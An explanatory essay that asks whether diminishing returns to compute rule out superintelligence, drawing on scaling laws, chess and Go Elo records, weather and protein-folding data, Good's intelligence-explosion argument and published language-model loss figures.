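# Does a Large Gap in Computing Power Produce a Large Gap in Capability? Diminishing Returns and the Case for Superintelligence

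## The question and the terms needed to follow it

AI systems generally get better when their developers use more compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. But on many tests, each further gain of the same size takes several times more compute than the one before. Researchers disagree about what this pattern implies for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, and for how quickly AI could reach that level.

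The simplest sceptical argument is that returns to compute diminish, so a machine with a million times more compute than another is only somewhat more capable. A machine with vastly more compute than a human brain would therefore think somewhat better than people do, but not by nearly as much as the word "superintelligence" suggests. It would also be only somewhat better at designing its successor, so there would be no runaway progress. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) describes an extreme version of this argument, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle" and does not accept. In this version, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one copy, and such machines are not worth their cost because human thinkers are cheaper.

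Recent versions of the argument draw their evidence from language models. The curve in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rises only about one to two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, for each tenfold increase in compute at the frontier. Part of that flattening comes from the exam, since the curve levels off near 95 percent and no score can pass 100. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) concludes that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), by Fogelson, Brown and the same three researchers, qualifies this conclusion by showing that the gap closes on some measures and persists on others, even when the measures track nearly the same skill.

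The reply is that the sceptical conclusion depends on three steps: compute has to turn into performance on tasks, performance into results such as profits, discoveries or victories, and results into further progress in AI. Diminishing returns at the first step do not settle the other two. In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described diminishing returns at the first step but large effects at the second. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, but that the social and economic value of each equal gain in intelligence is "super-exponential". (The second claim is much harder to measure than the first, and a company that buys a great deal of compute has an interest in it.) Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* addresses the third step. It estimates that AI software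 is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. In its model, that is enough for AI that improves AI software to speed up its own progress, even without more chips.

The writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar point in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a response to critics such as the author Ramez Naam, who thinks a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to create. Branwen breaks the critics' argument into premises, two of which concern rewards rather than computing. One is that an agent who solves a slightly larger problem gets only a slightly greater reward. The other is that slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledged in 2023 that relatively small improvements might also "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities.

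Gains at the first link can also shrink at the later ones. In a 2018 post for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, Edward Felten observed that a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement in computing had not made people ten billion times happier, because turning computing power into things people value seems to bring its own sharply diminishing returns. So the three-link reply shows only that each link needs to be measured, not that a large gap in compute has large effects.

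### Kinds of returns

"Diminishing returns" covers relations that behave very differently over a long range. Let *C* stand for compute and *P* for whatever it buys.

Returns are linear if output grows in proportion to input, *P* = *kC*, and sublinear if output grows less than proportionally. Two sublinear relations are common in AI. In a power law, *P* = *kC*<sup>*a*</sup>, multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies output by another fixed factor, whose size depends on the exponent *a*. Returns are sublinear when *a* is between 0 and 1. In a logarithmic relation, *P* = *P*<sub>0</sub> + *b* log<sub>10</sub>*C*, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, *b*, to output.

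| Relation | 10 times the compute | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 times the output | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Logarithmic | 1 step added | 3 steps added | 6 steps added |

Both power laws in the table are sublinear, but at a million times the compute, one yields 250 times as much as the other. A forecaster who knows that returns diminish therefore knows little without an estimate of the exponent. The logarithmic row is in different units from the rest because its formula gives a number of steps without specifying how much capability each step adds. Six steps might be the difference between a weak amateur and a world champion, or between two world champions.

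It also matters whether a claim is about the marginal return, which is what the next unit of compute adds, or the total return, which is what all the compute so far has produced. Under the power law with exponent 0.5, a millionfold increase in compute raises total output a thousandfold, but one more operation then adds only a thousandth of what it would have added at the start. Under logarithmic returns, the same increase cuts the marginal return to a millionth of its starting value, while the total is six steps higher and still rising. A company deciding whether to buy more chips needs to know the marginal return, but the gap between two machines depends on the total.

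AI researchers sometimes use "diminishing returns" in another sense. Branwen points out in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that people often mean a new model has done worse than the known power law predicted. A model can match that prediction exactly, and so show no diminishing returns in this sense, yet cost ten times as much as its predecessor for a modest gain.

Simple arithmetic shows how the links combine. Suppose performance is logarithmic in compute and rises one step with each tenfold increase, so that a million times more compute raises it six steps. If each step adds a fixed amount to results, results are also logarithmic in compute. If each step doubles results, six steps multiply them by 2<sup>6</sup> = 64, and results follow a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.3. If each step multiplies results by ten, six steps multiply them by a million, which cancels the diminishing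 returns of the first link. These multipliers are illustrative, and the real ones surely differ from field to field.

### Training compute, run-time compute and loss

A language model is a very large set of numbers used to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training compute is the computation developers use, once per model, to adjust those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, and later stages train it to follow instructions or solve problems. Run-time compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it works on a task. Developers can use it to let one copy think for longer or to run many copies side by side.

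Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a test text, so lower is better. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the logarithm and reverses its sign. The loss is the average:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> the probability given to the *i*-th one. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.30. Raising that probability to one in eight lowers the loss to 2.08. Researchers also use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss: 10 for the first model here and 8 for the second. The first model is as unsure, on average, as somebody choosing among ten equally likely words.

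Loss is a convenient measure because it changes smoothly with compute, but few people want a model only to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that most capabilities rise whenever loss falls. Even if they are right, a capability need not rise at a steady rate, and the same small drop in loss could greatly improve one skill and barely affect another.

Better algorithms complicate comparisons of compute, because a new method may reach the same performance with far fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much compute an older method would have needed for the same performance. For example, Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year hardware delivers 1.4 times more operations per dollar and, following a 2024 estimate, algorithmic progress makes each operation worth 2.8 times more. After five years, a developer with an unchanged budget can buy about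 5.4 times as many operations, and each achieves as much as about 170 did before. The developer's effective compute has grown more than 900-fold, mostly because of better algorithms. The third link therefore does not depend only on chip factories, because AI that finds better algorithms raises effective compute on existing chips.

### Good's argument and the objection to it

The idea of runaway AI progress goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and that "a further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough to match the baby Newton. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical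 one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

Three years later he gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). There he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good also guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. That bold guess belongs to the first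 link. If returns are logarithmic, doubling the compute gives less than a third of the gain in capability that a tenfold increase gives, so Good's guess would hold only if that smaller gain were enough to get from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence.

The argument shows that a better designer can produce a better design, but not how much better. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the improvements could continue forever without their total exceeding twice the first. Good's conclusion needs the stronger premise that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls this the "proportionality thesis."

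Later critics doubt this because each improvement may be harder than the last. Felten points to computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in playing strength. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, draws on economic studies of research, in which good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the doublings continued only because the industry put in far more labour and capital. Progress can therefore keep its pace even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows fast enough. The two sides disagree, as one of their main points of dispute, about whether AI systems could supply a comparable growth in effort.

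### Superintelligence and takeoff

Writers differ on how far a machine must exceed humans to count as superintelligent. Good's definition requires a machine that far surpasses any person. Chalmers considers one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, and other writers whom Thorstad cites require general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the human level. Claims about such multiples are hard to test because there is no agreed unit for measuring them. Even if a sceptic refuted these claims, a machine could still meet Good's definition.

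Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or longer. Yudkowsky, in a 2008 passage that Steve Newman quotes in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Forethought considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. This could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months. Bostrom's scheme would make that a moderate takeoff, but it would still be very fast for a government or company trying to respond.

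How fast AI improves and how capable it eventually becomes are separate questions. AI could improve quickly but stop not far above human ability, or it could reach superintelligence slowly. Exponential growth can also be fast or slow. Thorstad gives the example of intelligence growing at 2 percent a year, which would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If intelligence doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years.

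## What more computing power bought in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding

The first link, from compute to performance, is easiest to study in fields with decades of records on both. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered such records for computer chess, computer Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Within each field, every tenfold increase in compute went with a roughly equal gain in performance. Sceptics about superintelligence often cite this pattern. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from compute alone, or whether the gains were small.

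### The Elo scale

Chess and Go players express strength as an Elo rating, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If players A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, and a win counts as one point and a draw as half, A's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

For a gap of 100 points, the power of ten is 10<sup>−0.25</sup>, or about 0.56, and the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64 percent. A gap of 200 points gives 76 percent, and a gap of 400 gives 91 percent. At 400 points the stronger player collects ten points for every one the weaker player gets, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. (Whether Elo is a true scale of ability is a separate question.)

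### Five fields

Thompson and colleagues tracked chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They took ratings from games against people until 2006, and from the computer world championship after that, when machines had become too strong for human opponents. They measured compute by the number of positions a program examined per second. Each tenfold increase went with 242 more Elo points, close to the 200 that the builders of IBM's Deep Blue assumed when they planned the hardware to beat Garry Kasparov. For Go, the researchers worked out ratings from the ranks of human opponents and the handicaps they gave, and found 246 points per tenfold increase.

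The weather data come from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere. The capacity of the agency's supercomputers grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in three-day forecasts of maximum and minimum temperature fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

Protein folding is the problem of predicting the shape that a chain of amino acids folds into. A regular competition, CASP, scores predictions from 0 to 100 by how closely they match the structure found in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the competition and could extract compute figures for only five systems, including DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and 2. In oil exploration, they meant to study four companies but had usable data only for BP. They compared BP's computing capacity with the share of its exploratory offshore wells that struck oil or gas.

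| Field | Measure of performance | Change with 10 times the compute | Variation explained | Same estimate from step-to-step changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 | 88% | +93 (3% explained) |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 | 49% | +209 (24%) |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Error in °F | −0.33 | 94% | −0.21 (37%) |
| Protein folding | Similarity score, 0 to 100 | +6.7 | 87% | +7.5 (95%, from four data points) |
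| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate, percentage points | +43 | 85% | +22 (18%) |

### Why equal steps cost ever more compute

In chess and Go, returns diminish mainly because of the way programs look ahead. If each position allows *b* moves, a program that looks *d* half-moves ahead has to examine *b*<sup>*d*</sup> positions. Thompson and colleagues point out that with ten possible moves, four half-moves take 10,000 evaluations and six take a million. A program that can examine *N* positions therefore reaches a depth of log *N* / log *b*, so depth grows with the logarithm of compute. If each extra half-move adds about the same strength, Elo rises in a straight line as compute grows exponentially.

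Better programming changes the slope of that line. The developers of Stockfish, the leading free chess engine, explain that a program that examined every move would get only about eight to ten half-moves deep, even at millions of positions per second. Stockfish discards more than 90 percent of moves and, in deep searches, follows only about 1.5 per position on average. Search depth still grows logarithmically with compute, but much faster. With 30 moves per position, ten times the compute adds about 0.7 of a half-move, while with 1.5 it adds 5.7. However, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short forced win that an exhaustive search would find.

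Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how the air in each affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight, times the compute. This growth follows a power law and is much slower than that of a search tree. Each tenfold increase in compute improves forecasts only slightly, probably because a finer grid removes only part of the error and chaos in the atmosphere sets a further limit.

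We also cannot tell from these records whether returns in these fields are truly logarithmic. Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws to the same data, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, and in most fields these fit about as well as logarithms did. A power law with such a small exponent looks almost like a logarithm over the range observed so far, and their forecasts would differ noticeably only far beyond that range.

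### How much of the gain came from compute

Thompson and colleagues conclude that in most of these applications compute mattered at least as much as everything else combined. They base this on the share of variation in performance that compute explains statistically, which ranges from 49 to 94 percent. But hardware and software improved over the same decades, so a share calculated from compute alone includes some of the gains from better software. The researchers write that their figure implicitly covers the new algorithms needed to use the hardware.

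Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other, so the researchers also compared the change in performance from one observation to the next with the change in compute. In this test, the estimate for chess falls from 242 points to 93, and compute explains only 3 percent of the variation. For weather forecasts four or more days ahead, the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers reply that the test is harsh because programmers need time to exploit a new machine. They also argue that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that compute helps, and that organisations would not otherwise have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. These are good reasons to believe that compute improves performance, but they do not support the specific figure of 242 points.

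The BP estimate is even less reliable. The company's computing capacity grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth would have added nearly 230 points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100%. The estimate is possible only because the same analysis treats drilling as getting 14 points harder every year, as companies use up the easy sites.

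Tests that hold the software fixed show the effect of computing power more clearly. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller played the chess engine Komodo 9.3 in matches of 3,000 games, doubling the thinking time from one match to the next, as the Chessprogramming wiki records. The first doubling added 144 Elo points and the second 133, according to the forum thread *Doubling of time control*. Another thread, *Elo points gain from doubling time*, reports tests of several Komodo versions on old hardware, in which going from 3 to 6 seconds per move added about 90 points and going from 30 to 60 seconds added about 70. A formula fitted to those results gives a gain of 46 points for a doubling at tournament speed. Returns within a single program can therefore be worse than logarithmic, because each doubling adds less than the last.

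The contrast is greater in protein folding. Thompson and colleagues also studied Rosetta@home, which runs one prediction method on thousands of volunteers' computers. In the text, they report a gain of 3 to 8 percent from ten times more compute, but their regression results show 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one point on a 100-point scale. Across the five CASP systems, which used different methods, the same increase in compute came with a gain of 6.7 points. Much of the apparent return to compute in this field must therefore come from better methods, though some of those methods were useless without a great deal of compute.

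Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second in the 1990s. On the best hardware available in 2026, Stockfish 18 examines more than 500 million, only two and a half times as many. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase, that difference would add fewer than 100 points, yet Stockfish 18 is several hundred points stronger than Deep Blue. Most of the improvement must come from better selection of moves to search and better evaluation of the resulting positions, which may itself take more operations per position. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, years before Deep Blue did. The Stockfish developers reported that version 17, from 2024, analyses games at least six times faster than version 14, from 2021, at about the same quality. Software alone therefore gave users the equivalent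 of a sixfold increase in computing power in about three years.

### Jones's experiments on Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) avoided the problem of changing software by training all the agents with one method, AlphaZero. The agents played Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In AlphaZero, which was developed at DeepMind, a neural network learns a game entirely by playing against itself and then guides a search through possible moves.

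Strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until it levelled off at perfect play. Agents needed more compute to play well on larger boards, but strength rose at the same rate on every board size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

In Hex, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of its games. Jones noticed that a simple model gives the same result. In the model, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two times out of three. One reading is that extra compute lets an agent sample more strategies, which makes it more likely to find the better one. The odds of winning in this model equal the ratio of compute, so ten times the compute means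 ten wins for every loss, or exactly 400 Elo points. The measured gain in Hex was a little larger.

With the Elo formula, either slope can be turned into results between two players who differ only in compute:

| Compute advantage | Expected score at 242 points per tenfold increase (chess history) | Expected score at 500 points (Hex) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60% | 70% |
| 10 times | 80% | 95% |
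| 100 times | 94% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 times | 98.5% | 99.98% |

Jones also measured how much training compute can substitute for run-time compute, which the agent uses to search for moves during a game. An agent trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play at the same strength. Training happens only once but reduces the search needed in every game, so the exchange is attractive for an agent that will play often.

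### Felten's argument from chess

Felten described for Princeton CITP how gains in chess had stayed linear for more than 30 years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. He tested Good's argument by supposing that designing machines is like playing chess. Exponential gains in a designer's intelligence would then produce only linear gains in its designs, and machine intelligence would grow barely faster than in a straight line. Felten did not claim to know that machine design is like this, but he found it "very plausible" from his knowledge of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. He thought that believers in an intelligence explosion had to show otherwise. Thorstad concludes more broadly, from the five fields of Thompson and colleagues, that exponential growth in computer capacity leads at best to linear improvement on tasks related to intelligence.

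Felten's argument is weakest in the step from playing to designing. His graph relates hardware and algorithms to playing strength, which is the first link in the chain, but an argument about self-improvement depends on the third. Human programmers designed the engines in the graph, and none of those engines designed a better successor, so we can't use their record to predict whether such a process would speed up or fade.

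Linear growth was also enough to take machines past every human player. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program had a rating of about 800 in 1957, the level of a human beginner, although the sources for early ratings are poor. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2006 the engine Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any human has ever held, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. By 2020 the best engine stood at 3558. Machines took 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, and the curve shows no visible change at the point where they overtook people.

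In the sceptic's example, one machine has a million times more compute than another, which is six tenfold steps. At 242 Elo points a step, the gap is 1,452 points, and the weaker machine would score on average about one point in 4,300 games. The same gap would take an average player, rated about 1500, past Carlsen's record. This assumes that the slope holds over the whole range and that the game leaves room for further improvement, both of which are doubtful near the top. Still, it would be odd to call the stronger machine "only somewhat" better at chess.

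Chess engines are now so much stronger than people that the Stockfish developers say they can hardly place their engine on the human rating scale, because a person would have to play it long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. In 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could play the human champion on equal terms even if the champion had a thousand times more thinking time. *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes Nathan Myhrvold's argument that some mathematical problems are so hard to compute that people working on them need never fear for their jobs. Machines outplay people at chess and Go, which are hard in the same sense, so a problem can be intractable for everyone in its general form while some players are still far better at it than others.

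Some of Felten's readers objected that a straight line in Elo should count as exponential growth in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he replied that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one by changing the scale, and that Elo is the natural choice for chess because the chess authorities use it and space their classes of player evenly along it. He also expected ratings to level off on either scale within a few years as players approached perfect play, which he rated at about 3600 based on research by Ken Regan. A player that makes one imperfect move every two games plays half its games perfectly, so it should score at least 25 percent even against a perfect opponent, which puts it no more than about 200 points behind.

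Chess engines' improvement slowed, though later than Felten thought. In the slowest games that the Computer Chess Index (2026) covers, Stockfish gained about 56 points a year from February 2018 to October 2021, and about 14 a year from then until January 2026. Its developers still report a gain of up to 44 points for version 19, released later in 2026. Part of the slowdown comes from draws. The best engines now draw almost every game against each other from balanced openings, which compresses the differences between their ratings. Felten's figure of 3600 is hard to check directly because a rating depends on the opponents and conditions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, and the two lists use different sets of starting positions.

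### A fixed task and a fixed measure

Perfect play is the limit in chess. Once an engine makes no mistakes, more compute cannot raise its score, even if it could improve results on other tasks. Drilling success likewise cannot exceed 100 percent, and the error in a temperature forecast cannot fall below zero. If gains from compute level off near such a limit, that is weak evidence that they will level off on tasks where the limit is far away or does not exist.

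A curve for one task also doesn't show how much an improvement is worth. A reader asked Felten why an endless supply of near-perfect chess machines would not count as an explosion, and he answered that it would make very little difference to human life. That is true of chess, but weather forecasts are worth about $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, according to an estimate that Thompson and colleagues cite. Improving forecasts by a third of a degree may therefore be worth the cost of a great deal of computing power.

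Finally, the task in each of these fields stayed the same for decades while compute grew. A chess engine with a million times more compute still only plays chess, but a general system might use extra compute to do work it could not do before. Elo points and degrees Fahrenheit would not measure that kind of gain.

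## What more training compute buys in language models

Unlike a chess engine, a language model has no single task on which to measure its ability. But its pretraining does have a single measure, the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The loss falls so smoothly as training compute grows that researchers can describe it with a formula called a scaling law. Developers use scaling laws to forecast how good a model will be before they train it. We can also use them to estimate how much better a model would predict text with a million times more compute.

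### Two scaling laws

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss followed a power law in compute:

*L* = (*C*<sub>c</sub> / *C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

Here *C* is the training compute and *C*<sub>c</sub> is a fitted constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. The team advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and only a little for more text.

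Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed with that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted a formula with three terms:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. The first term is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text often doesn't determine the next word.

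Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against text. The loss is lowest when both grow at roughly the same rate. If a developer follows that rule, the second and third terms shrink together and the formula depends on compute alone. Gundlach and colleagues use this version of it in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*:

*L* = 1.7 + 1070 *C*<sup>−0.155</sup>

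Hoffmann's team tested the advice by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and was trained with about the same compute on much less text.

### The cost of halving the loss

Under a power law with exponent *a*, halving the law's output takes 2<sup>1/*a*</sup> times the compute. Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 gives a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, while the exponent of 0.155 from Hoffmann's fit gives 2<sup>6.45</sup>, or about ninety.

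The answers are so far apart mainly because they are about different quantities. The million is the cost of halving the total loss. The ninety is the cost of halving only the reducible loss, meaning the part above the floor. As compute grows, the reducible part becomes a small share of the total, so halving it makes less and less difference overall:

| Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the previous row |
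|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.85 | 2.55 | |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.42 | 2.12 | 17% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.20 | 1.90 | 10% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.10 | 1.80 | 5% |

Kaplan's formula has no floor, so every hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by 21 percent, however large the model already is. Hoffmann's formula has a floor of about 1.7, so no amount of compute can halve a total loss that is already below 3.4. At large scale, Kaplan's formula therefore predicts greater gains from added compute, even though the amount it requires seems enormous.

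Within the range of Kaplan's experiments, the two laws nearly agree. At 10<sup>20</sup> operations, ten times more compute lowers the total loss by 11 percent under Kaplan's formula and by 10 percent under Hoffmann's. The laws diverge only when extrapolated far beyond that range, as sceptics do when they quote the millionfold figure. That figure also changes greatly with small changes in the exponent. Kaplan's team reported an exponent of 0.057 for a slightly different way of counting compute, which would mean that halving the loss takes about 190,000 times more compute instead of a million.

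### The scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that AI has improved remarkably quickly, largely because developers scaled up their models, even though the scaling laws that encouraged them to do so describe extremely poor returns. If a developer has spent $10 million on a training run, then with unchanged prices and methods, halving the reducible loss would take about $900 million, and halving it again would take about $80 billion.

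Language models improved rapidly partly because the inputs grew extremely fast. In the figures that Gundlach and colleagues use, the compute used to train deep learning models grew fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and better algorithms made each operation 2.8 times as effective every year. Effective compute therefore grew 14-fold a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes a little over five years. This growth doesn't explain how one developer could get far ahead of another that benefits from the same progress.

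Halving the loss is also a much bigger step than it sounds. On a test that OpenAI uses internally, the loss fell by only 23 percent between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and a model that produced new results in mathematics. By Hoffmann's formula, total loss falls by 29 percent when compute increases a millionfold, from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The comparison is loose, because the two percentages are for loss on different texts and the later OpenAI model also gained a good deal from training after the pretraining stage, but it shows that a 29 percent lower loss doesn't mean a model is only 29 percent more capable.

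### How researchers measure better algorithms

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from how much less compute newer models need for the same performance. If one model needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations to reach a given score, and a model from two years later needs 10<sup>23</sup>, the methods have become ten times more efficient, which is a gain of about 3.2 times per year.

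The estimate of 2.8 times per year comes from a 2024 study of this kind by Anson Ho and colleagues, who measured performance by loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and another group of colleagues combined many benchmarks into a single scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. Over five years, the higher rate would multiply effective compute by almost 7,800, compared with about 170 at the lower rate.

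A third approach measures progress against money spent instead of operations. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running models on benchmarks in *The Price of Progress*. They argue that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, so scores alone give a distorted picture of progress per dollar. Prices are also an imperfect measure of algorithmic progress, because they fall when chips improve or companies compete harder for customers.

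All these methods give one multiplier per year, as if a better algorithm helped every developer equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives reason to doubt this. The 2024 study implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed the period's main innovations from small models, one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from published work added less than another tenfold.

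Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which process a whole stretch of text at once. The researchers trained both kinds at several sizes and found that transformers' loss falls faster as compute increases, so their advantage grows from small in small models to very large in large ones. After allowing for this, the researchers could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold.

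Some invented numbers show how a slightly better exponent has this effect. Suppose an old and a new method give the same reducible loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, but the new method's exponent is a tenth larger. To match the new method's loss at 10<sup>20</sup> operations, the old method would need 2.5 times as much compute. At 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it would need ten times as much. The same idea would therefore be a modest improvement for a researcher with a small computer and a major one for a company with a huge computer. So part of what appears in the records as better algorithms is a return to scale, which only developers with a lot of compute receive in full.

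Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world when they appeared. Outsiders had typically overestimated their training compute.

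If that is right, one model may be more capable than another without having used more training compute. It also suggests that outsiders have underestimated algorithmic progress, which they measure by comparing performance with estimated compute. If a recent model used less compute than they assumed, its methods must be more efficient than they thought. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need a great deal of it for the experiments that lead to a better method, even if the final training run is fairly small.

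### OpenAI's loss figures

Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models. OpenAI did so on November 22, 2026, when its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress and base safety standards partly on it. Pachocki regards most AI techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. A predictor can also compress text, because text that it predicts well takes fewer bits to store. If the loss on a file falls by 23 percent, the compressed file can be 23 percent smaller.

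The figures are for base models, which have only been pretrained. OpenAI measured them all on the same text, which came from its own code and was kept out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists two of the models in between.

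| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 |
| Model producing new mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

These losses are well below Hoffmann's floor of 1.7 because the text is computer code, which is repetitive and follows strict rules, so it is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

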